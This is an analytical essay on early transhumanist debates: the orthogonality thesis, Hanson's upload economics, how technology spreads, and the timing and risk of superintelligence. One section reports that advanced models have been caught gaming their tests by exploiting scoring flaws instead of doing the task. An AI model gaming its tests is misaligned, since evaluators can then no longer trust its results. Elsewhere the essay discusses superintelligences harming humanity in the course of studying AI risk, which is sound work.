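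Suppose that a state worth 6 is five moves away and a state worth 10 is fifteen moves away. RatioBot can't see the better state, so it heads for the one worth 6. RatioBotII heads for the one worth 10. The two robots have identical lists, so RatioBotII's greater intelligence hasn't given it finer tastes, though a spectator might think it had. RatioBotII is only better at reaching states with high numbers on the list. If the list gave the highest number to something horrible, the smarter robot would reach it more often.

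Yudkowsky objected that human minds don't work this way, and Bostrom agreed. Yudkowsky thought people hold purposes much as they hold other beliefs, and drop a purpose when its justification fails, as some do when they lose their religion. He asked whether Bostrom's fundamental values, which included health, happiness and the chance for everyone to grow, were true, and Bostrom answered, "I don't understand that sentence."

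As Yudkowsky said, people do give up causes when they learn that the facts are against them. Bostrom could explain most of these cases as changes in people's beliefs about how to get what they want. Someone who stops trusting in healing crystals, for instance, may still want to be healthy. Religious conversion is harder to explain this way, because converts often say that their deepest aims have changed. But Bostrom needed only to show that a mind could become more intelligent without revising its values, and RatioBot shows this regardless of how human minds work.

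Yudkowsky's more radical answer was that an AI doesn't need goals at all. He said he could write one that operated without initial goals, and he thought that superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems and that their choices would follow from what they knew. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so anything that behaves intelligently must have some purpose. A military commander can do his job without emotion, but he has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

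Bostrom had the stronger argument. A commander who knows everything about a battlefield still can't decide whether to attack, retreat or make peace until he knows what outcome he wants. Yudkowsky said his own fundamental value was now "do what is right", which Bostrom thought was close to saying "do what is best" and therefore empty. Yudkowsky pointed out that this value ranked above his desire for a Singularity, which he would abandon if he thought it wrong. Such a value can guide someone who already has some idea of what is right, but it would not guide a machine that had no such idea.

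In practice Yudkowsky trusted his theory less than he sometimes suggested. In the same post he said he was content to let transhumans make their own judgements, but would actively oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity. He reasoned that any being intelligent enough to do this without risking a horrible mistake could succeed despite his opposition.

### Spare atoms

In March 1999 Yudkowsky called the treatment people could expect from the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip". Brown was much more optimistic. He thought a seed AI that could quickly become a Power by itself would soon move from nanotechnology to something more exotic, and he couldn't imagine it caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms.

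Bostrom asked, "Why not?" He argued that if the Power was even slightly better off with people's atoms, everybody could end up dead, unless its makers had been wise enough to ensure that it was ethical.

Brown gave two answers. First, he argued that the Power would invent its own ethics long before it became a full superintelligence, and that it was more likely than people to be correct. The first answer relies on the claim that Bostrom had already disputed. Second, Brown argued that moving matter would take too long. He supposed that the Power would think 10¹² times as fast as a human and asked how willing anyone would be to wait several days at that speed. To the Power, three days would seem as long as about eight billion years do to a person. He expected it to escape into some custom-made reality, or move to a place better suited to its projects, such as the surface of a neutron star,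 before it had bothered with much of the Earth.

This argument is ingenious, but it assumes that the Power has a human trait, impatience. A very fast mind need not be bored by waiting, and it could leave simple machines to dismantle the planet while it did something else. It might also want something that only matter can provide. In his comment for Hanson's discussion in September 1998, Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible. Such a mind would have trouble making benches on a neutron star, and it would make fewer of them for every planet it left alone.

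Bostrom used the bench example to argue against the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" against its goals and choose a worthy one. He thought this was at most a fact about human psychology, which a superintelligence might not share. He found nothing implausible about a superintelligence that builds benches, except that it was hard to see why anyone would create it. He expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake.

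### The orthogonality thesis

Fourteen years later, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized the park bench example into what it called the orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If intelligence and goals are the two axes of a graph, nearly every point is a possible mind. Bostrom made a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to become less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

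His new examples included an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. In 1998 he had wondered why anybody would build such a thing. By 2012 he thought it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like this than one with human values, so a careless builder could create one unintentionally.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which makes his orthogonality thesis easier to defend. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, argued that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act and that some desire is always necessary. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could hold every true moral belief and still not be moved to act on them. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them,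 or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

The thesis could hold even if moral facts exist and nobody can fully grasp them without obeying them, because a mind might be a superb planner yet lack whatever faculty people need to grasp them fully. Bostrom borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, but observed that the man might still be excellent at planning to get what he preferred.

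A machine that could outplan all of humanity would be just as dangerous if philosophers agreed to call it unwise. Bostrom's warning therefore doesn't depend on how he defines intelligence, although people who count wisdom as part of intelligence can still say that a truly intelligent mind would be good.

A better objection is that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people have used them to conclude that slavery is wrong and that strangers matter. Perhaps reasoning is a single general ability, and a machine that reasoned well about everything else would reason well about ethics too. This could be true of many of the minds people are likely to build. Bostrom claimed only that high intelligence without goodness is possible, and did not estimate how common it would be. But the people who turned against slavery were already capable of sympathy, and argument extended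 it to more people. A machine designed to build benches might follow the same arguments without having any sympathy to extend.

Bostrom also described one way a selfish mind might deliberately become better. Partners may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust, so the agent could benefit from rewriting itself to value keeping its promises as an end in itself, and from letting the others inspect the change. Intelligence would then tend to produce decent behaviour among equals. Humans would get much less protection, because they would have little that a Power needed and might be unable to check what it had done to itself.

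### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky gradually came round to Bostrom's side of the argument. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* lists the posts in which he described the change and dates it to roughly 2000 to 2003. By 2001 he was recommending Friendly AI, but according to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he still saw it as a precaution and was unsure whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

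Yudkowsky traced the final break to a science fiction story he was trying to write, in which a physical effect forced a particular outcome and therefore also the earlier events that led to it. The effect wasn't a mind and hadn't evolved, but it resembled both human intelligence and natural selection, which he had been thinking of as opposites. All three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

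This made it easier for him to stop imagining a wise person inside the machine. An optimiser needs a model that connects actions with their results, and a function that scores the results. With a different function, the same machinery will steer towards a different future, whether or not that future is worth having. He later concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. Roughly, it would have converted everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He was embarrassed to have missed this for six years.

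In *Could Anything Be Right?*, another post from 2008, he argued against asking a machine to discover morality from nothing. When he was younger, he had claimed to know nothing about morality and had expected a superintelligence to find the right answer because it was superintelligent. But the machine would need a procedure for finding that answer, and its programmers would have to supply either that procedure or another that would lead to it. If they knew nothing about morality, they would have no reason to think one program more likely to succeed than another. Even deciding to think about the question means choosing one procedure over others, such as consulting a Ouija board.

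This is also a problem with his 1998 advice to Bostrom, "Seek out correct answers." Somebody still has to specify what would make a moral answer correct, which means choosing values for the machine. Programmers can specify correctness for chess or arithmetic because they already know what counts as winning a game or getting a sum right.

Yudkowsky thought people had to start from what they would recognise as right, and could then criticise and improve it. For example, they might accept for now that joy is better than sorrow, and revise that if they found a good reason to. He didn't conclude that morality is merely a matter of opinion, and had come close to Bostrom's view that people already know some moral truths. One reader objected in the comments that instincts in human DNA are just as arbitrary as a stone tablet that says "thou shalt murder". This is a reasonable worry about whether morality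 has any deeper foundation, but it is no reason to expect a machine without those instincts to arrive at human morality.

Yudkowsky warned that he could no longer remember the exact order of events and could hardly bear to read his old writing. The argument doesn't depend on his memory or on his having changed sides. Anyone can check that a program doesn't need a good goal to steer the future effectively.

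### Capable models that game their tests

In 1998 the only known intelligent beings were people. By 2026 developers could test very capable machines, and the results didn't support the idea that good conduct comes automatically with intelligence. Testers have repeatedly caught advanced models gaming their tests, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

A model needs some ability to find such a flaw, and that ability evidently doesn't stop it from using the flaw. This shows that capability doesn't guarantee good conduct in today's systems, but not that it makes conduct worse, since a developer could train two equally capable models to behave quite differently.

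A defender of the young Yudkowsky could fairly reply that none of these models is a superintelligence. He made his prediction about Powers and never claimed that every clever machine built before them would be ethical. Doing a task as its designers intended is also a sign of obedience more than of goodness, since a bad person might follow instructions exactly where a good one might exceed them to prevent a disaster.

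The tests also provide no evidence for or against moral realism. A machine may misbehave because there are no moral truths, because it hasn't discovered them, or because it knows them and doesn't care. A model that could state a limit and crossed it anyway would be a small example of what Bostrom described, but the limit would be a company's rule, not a moral truth. Perfect behaviour would not have proved Yudkowsky right either, because developers train their models to behave well, and nobody could tell from the result what a mind would have discovered without that training.

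## Who would bear the economic costs?

A machine that follows every rule its developers trained into it can still leave people unable to earn a living if it does their work for less. Four years before he organised the debate on Vinge's Singularity, Robin Hanson described in an essay for *Extropy* how this might happen without anyone intending harm.

### Copying a lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that designing intelligence from scratch is so hard that engineers learn to upload people first. They would need good models of small brain units, such as synapses or cells, and a record of how a particular brain connects them. They wouldn't have to know how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding the program.

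An upload could do a person's job, and a copy of the upload could start work at once, with no childhood or training to pay for. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more of her. If somebody offers to lend the money for a copy's hardware, she agrees as long as she expects the copy to find its life worth living even while it repays the loan. Whether the copy would be the same person makes no difference to the economics. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so copying continues until the wage barely covers the cost of running one more lawyer plus the least she would accept to live on.

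Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 human lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and that one lawyer has been uploaded and can be copied. Each copy needs $15,000 a year for her loan, electricity and repairs, and another $5,000 to find life worth living. At the old wage a new copy would earn $80,000 more than she needs, so the upload and her lender both want to make more copies. Each one lowers the wage slightly, and copying stops when the wage reaches $20,000. If clients still spend $100 million a year on contracts, they now employ 5,000 lawyers, all copies of the same woman. Lenders and suppliers of hardware and power receive $75 million, and the copies live on the remaining $25 million. If a second upload is just as good and would accept $1,000 to live on, her copies can take over the trade at $16,000.

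Hanson expected some jobs to last longer than others. Janitors would be safer than programmers because early uploads would have poor bodies. Learning a job would also take time, since most people learn by working beside colleagues. But uploads could enter a trade without prior training, because somebody would lend a copy the money for training as long as the wage covered the cost of learning. A family of copies could keep its wages up by agreeing to limit its numbers, but only if no rival family undercut it.

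### Who would be richer

Hanson saw good as well as bad in this outcome. The lawyer chose to have many poorer copies instead of one richer self, much as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. Total wealth would also rise even as wages fell, so the human race as a whole would own more.

His point about choice is fair for the first lawyer but less convincing for her successors. Hanson expected lenders to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay. Before long, most uploads would descend from the few people most willing to work hard for very little. They might sincerely say that their lives were worth living, but lenders would have selected them for saying so. Some copies would have no choice at all. Hanson warned that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions more and torture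 them into working as slaves.

Whether an ordinary person gains depends on where their income comes from. The next example, also invented, assumes wages fall to a fifth of their old level while income from capital, such as shares and property, triples.

| Person | Wages before | Capital income before | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives by wages | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
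| Has some savings | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $38,000 |
| Earns half from each | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Lives on capital | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

The four together are 39% richer, but two of them are poorer. On these figures, a person needs to get about 29% of their income from capital to break even.

Hanson therefore advised his readers to buy shares and property before the change came, and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. But people without savings have only those wages to trade, and buyers who also expected uploads would offer very little for them. So the advice is most useful to people who are already well off or who act long before anyone else is worried.

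Hanson preferred to tax uploads and copies rather than ban them, and to give the money to people who would otherwise lose. In the table, the two winners gain a total of $130,000 and the two losers lose a total of $52,000, so a 40% tax on the gains would fully compensate the losers. He admitted that governments have often failed to find such bargains. He also noted that if people counted each copy as a person, a tax on copies would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

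There could be great inequality among uploads too. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every job, because they would have more experience than latecomers and employers would already trust them. He thought a delay would increase their lead, because computers would get cheaper in the meantime, making it easier for the first uploads to copy themselves and speed up.

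He wasn't very worried that uploads would seize everything by force. Short people don't rise up one night to kill the tall, he argued, because they live and work with tall people and have tall friends. Segregated groups revolt more often, so he thought it unwise to banish uploads to space or treat them as property. Max M Rasmussen, another contributor to the Extropians list, worried in January 1997 about the people who lost out. If a technical elite held all the power, he wrote, the dissatisfied would no longer be a minority, and some of them might use a weapon of mass destruction in the hope of gaining some kind of chance. If Rasmussen was right, the winners would have a selfish reason to compensate the losers.

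### Does technology spread fast enough?

The losers would be better off if they could soon get the new technology themselves. Anders Sandberg discussed this in a 1998 comment. He argued that a group that gets a useful technology first is more likely to get the next one first. If progress builds on itself and moves faster than knowledge spreads, the gap between groups grows, and if progress is exponential, the gap grows exponentially too.

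The gap between the leaders and everyone else depends on how fast technology improves and how fast it spreads. If the leaders' technology doubles in power every two years and everyone else gets it four years late, the leaders are always two doublings ahead, or four times as powerful. If progress speeds up to a doubling every three months and the delay stays at four years, they are sixteen doublings ahead, or 65,536 times as powerful. For the ratio to stay the same, the delay would have to shrink in proportion to the doubling time.

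Sandberg had some evidence that delays were shrinking, since successive technologies had spread through society faster and faster. In the 1980s the Swedes called the mobile phone *yuppie-nalle*, the yuppie's teddy bear, because almost nobody except the rich had one. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population did, and it was no longer a status symbol. Information spreads especially easily, because people who teach it still have it. But Sandberg saw that people with advanced knowledge might trade it mainly with one another, and that researchers in poor countries often couldn't afford the journals in their field.

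Vinge expected geography to matter less. He thought something like a third world might be scattered through every country, perhaps city block by city block.

Sandberg was sceptical of predictions that one group would use superintelligence or nanotechnology to rule everyone else. He thought the technology would have to be practically impossible to stop, even by simple means such as hiding and infiltration. Its owner would need a long enough lead to prevent anybody from developing a rival, the ability to detect attempts, and the willingness to use the technology even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally. The United States did not meet these conditions with nuclear weapons, since it couldn't stop other countries from building their own. Sandberg expected any new technology to have plenty of competitors and early prototypes.

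He also argued that a small group can't get far ahead in everything because it needs specialists in too many fields. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy. This is a good argument about human groups, but Hanson's uploads weaken it considerably. A company with one very able upload could train each copy in a different field and have a nation's worth of specialists without hiring anyone. Sandberg said he had assumed little about ways of amplifying intelligence, which he thought could increase both growth and the spread of technology.

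### What trade can and cannot promise

Sandberg's most hopeful argument relied on the law of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 pages of designs or cook 100 meals, while a person can manage one page or one meal. The machine gives up ten pages for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. If the person sells meals to the machine for five pages each, both gain. Sandberg concluded that an advanced group would do better to trade with a backward one than to ignore it, and would even have a reason to teach it, since a richer neighbour would be a better customer.

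The law does not guarantee that the person can live on the proceeds. In the example, the machine buys meals because its own time is scarce. But if anyone can rent another machine for $10 an hour, and it cooks 100 meals in that time, each meal costs 10 cents and nobody will pay a human cook more than 10 cents for an hour's work. The cook may starve at that wage, even if trading is still slightly better than not trading.

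Comparative advantage therefore protects people best when superhuman workers are few or costly to add. A single superintelligence might hire humans for a long time because its own time would be more valuable on other work. If copying is cheap, people lose this protection, because an employer who needs more work done can make another superhuman worker. People would then have to live on something other than ordinary wages, such as income from land or shares, a public income, or pay from customers who specifically want a human.

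In 1998 Vinge repeated that technological unemployment would be a sign of the Singularity, but specified that it had to be true and persistent, rather than the ordinary movement of jobs between sectors. Another sign would be that the best research organisations were no longer short of scientists and engineers. He added that if people began to argue about the economic return on technology, they should ask "just who (or what)" was getting it.

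The evidence from 2026 is mixed. That August, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their 2025 study of American employment, under a new title that begins "No Widespread Displacement". But they also found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Hanson's model predicts that experienced workers would lose their wages too if copies could do the whole job, so the gap looks more like machines taking over tasks that employers used to give to beginners. It also doesn't meet Vinge's test, since the young people may yet find work elsewhere. Still, people in their early twenties usually have little capital, so on Hanson's analysis they would be among the most exposed if the gap spread.

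### Could people simply stay out of it?

Benford expected most people to stay out of the Singularity, and the physicist Michael Nielsen gave a reason why machines might let them. He argued that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, and that they mostly don't compete for the same things. Superintelligent machines might likewise settle in a niche that people don't occupy and have little reason to take over the rest. Nielsen also pointed out that very intelligent people don't always want power, giving the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. He suggested that people might even use such machines as they use the *Penicillium* fungus, although he allowed that one could say the fungus was using people.

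Vinge found this plausible, but warned that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain in human territory after the best had left for somewhere more interesting. Nielsen's argument is strongest for machines that are very unlike us. Hanson's uploads are a bigger problem for it because they are copies of people and would look for the same jobs.

In *The Age of Robots*, Hans Moravec (1993) planned to keep robots out of the human niche by law rather than rely on them to choose another. He expected robots to displace human labour so completely that, in a "ridiculous extreme", they would fill warehouses with goods nobody could afford. Owners would still receive dividends, and everyone else might live by serving them, as townspeople once served the gentry. Moravec thought a democratic majority would not tolerate this. One remedy, which he took from the engineer James Albus, was to give every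 citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries. Another was to tax robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, while gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth.

This would spare people the poverty Hanson's example threatens, but they would depend on keeping political control over companies far cleverer than they are. Moravec wanted to build the law into the companies' motives, and expected other companies to act as police if one went wrong. He also expected the companies to study their customers so closely that they could steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". If companies could steer voters that easily, people might soon lose their pensions.

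People on Earth could improve their health, looks, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted to go further would give up the vote, police protection, the public income and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get complete freedom in space and a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable home there. Moravec suggested that cautious emigrants might leave behind copies of themselves, altered to prefer staying. Extropians could have read this well before the 1998 debate, since Moravec (1994) also published the essay in the proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference.

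He used the name Exes, short for ex-humans, for both the emigrants and any robot companies whose parent firms on Earth had failed. In an interview excerpted by Elon University, he described an orphaned company as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Exes would trade and cooperate, but they would probably eat those who fell behind and use their matter and useful thoughts.

In January 2001 the list member Jim Fehlinger summarised the later book version of the scheme and said that the first Exes would pick off newcomers as they left Earth. Samantha Atkins asked where Moravec had written this. She found it very unlikely, because space is vast and the Exes would probably value extra minds too highly to waste energy "squabbling at the doorway". Moravec had suggested this in the 1993 essay, where he compared late emigrants to newly hatched turtles scrambling to the sea beneath greedy birds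 and thought being eaten might be routine for them. Atkins had a reasonable point about the waste, but a newcomer's matter and energy might be worth more to an Ex than the newcomer's company. If so, the severance payment is a good bargain only for people who leave early, and those who wait to see how others fare could be killed.

### Competition and the things people enjoy

Moravec wrote elsewhere that in the long run survival requires change "in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors keep raising the standard. Hanson quoted the passage on the list in May 2000 as one he especially liked. In his own essay, he had similarly predicted that selection would eliminate any "frills" that took more from long-term productivity than they added, though he didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible.

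In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which had been half-written since 2001, Bostrom argued that evolution among minds able to copy and alter themselves could keep producing more capable beings and still end badly. People like humour, love, art, games and conversation partly because these were useful to their ancestors, for instance as hard-to-fake displays of health or wit. If future minds could inspect one another's abilities directly, such displays would no longer be useful. The most successful minds might then do nothing but work. Or they might replace one part of their thinking after another with efficient standard modules, until the economy was full of intelligent activity that nobody consciously experienced.

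If competition lasted, a small advantage would be enough for minds that never rest to acquire most wealth. Suppose these minds own 1% of all wealth and increase it by 5% a year, while everyone else spends a little on enjoyment and increases theirs by 4%. After 500 years, the tireless minds own about 55%. Uploads running 260 times as fast as people, the speed of Hanson's tiny uploads, would experience those 500 years in less than two calendar years.

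But in this example, the minds that enjoy themselves still grow 4% richer each year, even though their share of the total wealth shrinks. Hanson thought people who declined to copy themselves could similarly leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". Bostrom's argument is more worrying where people need something in fixed supply, such as land or sunlight, because the tireless minds could outbid them for it.

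When Bostrom announced the paper on the SL4 list, one member, Sebastian Hagen, said that one of the first things he might do after uploading was turn himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind. He didn't see why humour, love and friendship should matter to the value of human life. Michael Wilson asked him what else human life consisted of. Jeff Medina doubted that removing conscious experience would help anyone compete, since blind people are no fitter than sighted ones. Wilson thought removing it would make a mind much more efficient. Bostrom's first outcome doesn't depend on who was right, because it requires only that rest and play use some resources.

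Peter McCluskey asked whether anyone should be upset if fully informed people chose to give up leisure. Perhaps nobody should if the choice affected only them, but whenever a mind gives up leisure, its competitors may have to do the same or fall behind. Wilson therefore thought nobody should be free to make the change unless everyone it might affect had understood and approved the consequences.

Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a world government or a superintelligence. It could tax or restrain the minds that would otherwise crowd out the rest. Wilson saw that this was much like Yudkowsky's Sysop. To keep the things they enjoy, people might have to accept a power that no competitor could challenge.

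## Is it worse to hurry or to wait?

A world government strong enough to restrain superhuman workers would take a long time to set up, and a benevolent AI would take longer to build than a careless one. People would die during either wait, but a superintelligence built badly in a hurry might kill everyone. Vinge framed this choice at the start of his 1993 essay by asking whether people could avoid the Singularity and, if not, whether they could guide events so as to survive it.

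### The friends of the Singularity

In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a mailing list, announced in *LIST* (1999), for people who had already decided to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". People had complained that the Extropians list rarely discussed what to do now, that nobody on it had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor. Yudkowsky therefore approved each member himself. He expected members to have more brains than money, so he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" who was slightly interested.

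He excluded discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether a future was desirable in principle, and sent anyone who wanted it back to the Extropians. A working group can reasonably refuse to debate its purpose every week, but the people most likely to act on the idea would hear most of the objections somewhere else, or not at all.

The following year, Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who works to that end. Singularitarians also had to be willing to share humanity's fate and to count another member's success as their own. Expecting the Singularity was not enough, and wanting it for oneself was not enough either, which excluded den Otter, who hoped to transcend before anyone else could.

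Yudkowsky's moral case for haste began with the 150,000 people who, he wrote, die every day. He wanted to stop all of those deaths, along with poverty, torture and child abuse. He argued that delay would leave humanity with the same basic choices later, while many people then alive would die of old age. All four of his grandparents were living, and he wanted them to stay alive.

He also argued that nobody could put off the Singularity forever. Even if humanity survived another thousand years, somebody would eventually build an AI or enhance a brain, whatever safeguards were in place. This is probably true, but it isn't a reason to do so next year rather than in fifty years. To argue for the earlier date, he needed a reason to think the years in between would be dangerous.

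### Outracing nanotechnology

In January 1999 Yudkowsky told Billy Brown that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. He predicted that researchers would naively publish what they knew, and someone would reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines. The other likely disaster, he thought, was a nuclear war that broke out because one side feared the other's nanotechnology. Brown thought this too pessimistic, and said that people at the Foresight Institute, which studied the technology, had thought a good deal about how to avoid it.

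A year later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a schedule based on this fear. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he estimated that it had to be built by then to arrive before more destructive technologies. He didn't claim that these were the most likely dates, and he said he would be overjoyed to have until 2020.

The nuclear half of the argument is weaker than he had sometimes made it sound. He now thought a nuclear war would set civilisation back ten to fifty years but probably wouldn't wipe out humanity, since Australia, for instance, might survive. That would be an immense horror, but avoiding it would justify risking extinction only if the risk were fairly small.

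He also had a fallback in case AI lost the race to nanotechnology. People could build self-sustaining space stations, out of the line of fire, and he wanted somebody to start designing them in advance. As long as some intelligent life survived in the Solar System, he thought, a Singularity would follow sooner or later. This plan gives people who fear for the species something to do besides hurrying, but it does very little for the six billion people who would still have been on Earth, including his grandparents.

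Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* says that Yudkowsky predicted nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. His wording in the *Plan* was more careful, but no nanotechnology weapon capable of this appeared by 2010 or in the sixteen years after. A project that cut corners to meet his deadline would have taken a real risk to avoid a danger that was not imminent.

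In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky also recommended comparing possible actions by their expected value. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to a Singularity with a probability of 50%. Another leads to war with a probability of 20% and to a Singularity with a probability of 45%. Suppose that a Singularity is worth 100, a war is worth 0, and an ordinary future with neither is worth M. The two actions are then worth

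first action: 0.50 × 100 + 0.20 × M = 50 + 0.20M
second action: 0.45 × 100 + 0.35 × M = 45 + 0.35M

The second is better if M is more than about 33. So anyone who thinks ordinary history is worth more than about a third as much as a Singularity should accept a smaller chance of the Singularity to reduce the chance of war. Yudkowsky would have put M much lower, because he believed ordinary history would soon end in either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and most of his case for haste depends on that belief.

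### What a year's delay would cost

At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die each year, which was 0.9% of the six billion people alive in 2000. If a successful Singularity would have saved them all, delaying it by a year would lose 0.9% of humanity, while extinction would kill everyone. The delay would therefore save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.9 percentage points.

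This calculation assumes that only people now alive count, that every life counts equally, and that a successful Singularity ends death immediately and for everyone. If it prevented only half of all deaths, a reduction of 0.45 points would be enough. Counting lives equally is reasonable if everyone stands to gain thousands of years, since an 80-year-old and an 8-year-old would then lose almost the same amount. If people gained only an ordinary lifespan in good health, extinction would be worse by comparison, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill the children.

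The figure of 0.9 is also too high if the Singularity is dangerous, because some of the people who died waiting would have died in the Singularity anyway. Let q be the chance of extinction if somebody builds a superintelligence now. Then the expected number of survivors is (1 − q) × 6,000 million. After a year's wait, the chance of extinction is q′ and the expected number is (1 − q′) × 5,945 million. The two are equal when

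q − q′ = (1 − q) × 0.0092

If q is 70%, in line with what Yudkowsky had told den Otter, the break-even reduction is only 0.28 percentage points. By his own estimate, then, a year spent on safety would have been worth the lives lost to the delay if it raised the chance of survival from 30% to 30.3%.

He would have answered that the year of waiting was itself dangerous. The next figures include a chance that some other catastrophe, such as a war with nanotechnology, kills everybody during the delay. They are the number of percentage points by which a year's delay must lower the risk from superintelligence to break even.

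| Risk of extinction if built now | No other danger | 1% chance of another catastrophe that year | 3% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A 3% annual danger more than quadruples the improvement that people need. Understandably, someone who expected nanotechnological war within a decade wanted to hurry, and someone who didn't expect it thought him reckless.

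However, nobody in 2000 could say whether a year's work would lower the risk by a tenth of a point or by ten points. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky said that he never did such sums, because rough estimates were usually enough to give clear advice. He added that if small changes in the estimates changed the advice, people should decide some other way. By that rule, the arithmetic can't settle whether to wait a year, but it does show that the death toll justifies haste only if waiting would achieve very little.

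When Yudkowsky wrote the *Principles*, he had some reason to think that waiting would achieve very little, because he still thought a superintelligence would probably be highly ethical. If so, its makers could do little to improve the outcome. Once he decided that somebody had to design its benevolence, an extra year could make a large difference. He had helped to found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to get a seed AI built. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

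### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom got a very different answer by including future people. In his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", he considered how many people could live if civilisation spread through the galaxies nearest to our own. He estimated that every second of delay in settling those galaxies lost the potential for about a hundred trillion lives, even if everyone had an ordinary biological body.

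Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, even though delay wastes potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste a minute fraction of the lives they could support, whereas extinction would waste all of them. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

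If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth ten million years of that future. A year's delay loses a billionth of the total, so a reduction in risk of one ten-millionth of a percentage point would make up for that loss. That is about nine million times smaller than the reduction required if only living people count.

Anyone who accepts Bostrom's premise therefore has an overwhelming reason for caution. But many people don't accept it, because a person who never exists can't miss anything, while Yudkowsky's grandparents would have lost their lives. Bostrom acknowledged that for those who care only about people who already exist, speed matters as well as safety.

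*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal illness, since everyone now alive will otherwise die. Under many of the paper's assumptions, existing people should accept a substantial risk of catastrophe. The best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use.

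The comparison with surgery is useful, but a surgical patient can decide for herself. A superintelligence would affect everyone at once, and some people can wait longer than others. A woman of 85 might gladly accept a one in four risk of death for the chance to become young again. A woman of 20 could wait thirty years for better odds and still expect to be alive. If the developers follow the older woman's wishes, they risk six decades of the younger woman's life without her agreement.

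### Joy's proposal and the replies

Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought people should give up some technologies altogether. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), he singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large installations, these technologies might need little more than knowledge, so a small group could do immense damage by accident or on purpose.

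A passage in one of Kurzweil's books was part of what alarmed Joy. It predicted that people would let machines make more and more of their decisions, because the machines would make them better, until people depended on them too much to stop. Joy agreed with a good deal of this and then found that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology. Joy had no sympathy for the murders but felt he had to answer the argument.

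Bill Joy's answer was relinquishment. He wanted people to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The United States' decision to give up biological weapons encouraged him. He also called for inspections, and for scientists to adopt a code of conduct like a doctor's oath.

More replied the same year in "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future". He considered relinquishment unworkable and wrong because some people would ignore a ban, enforcing it would require authoritarian means, and everyone would lose treatments for disease and ageing. His last objection is Yudkowsky's argument about the death toll, applied to medicine in general.

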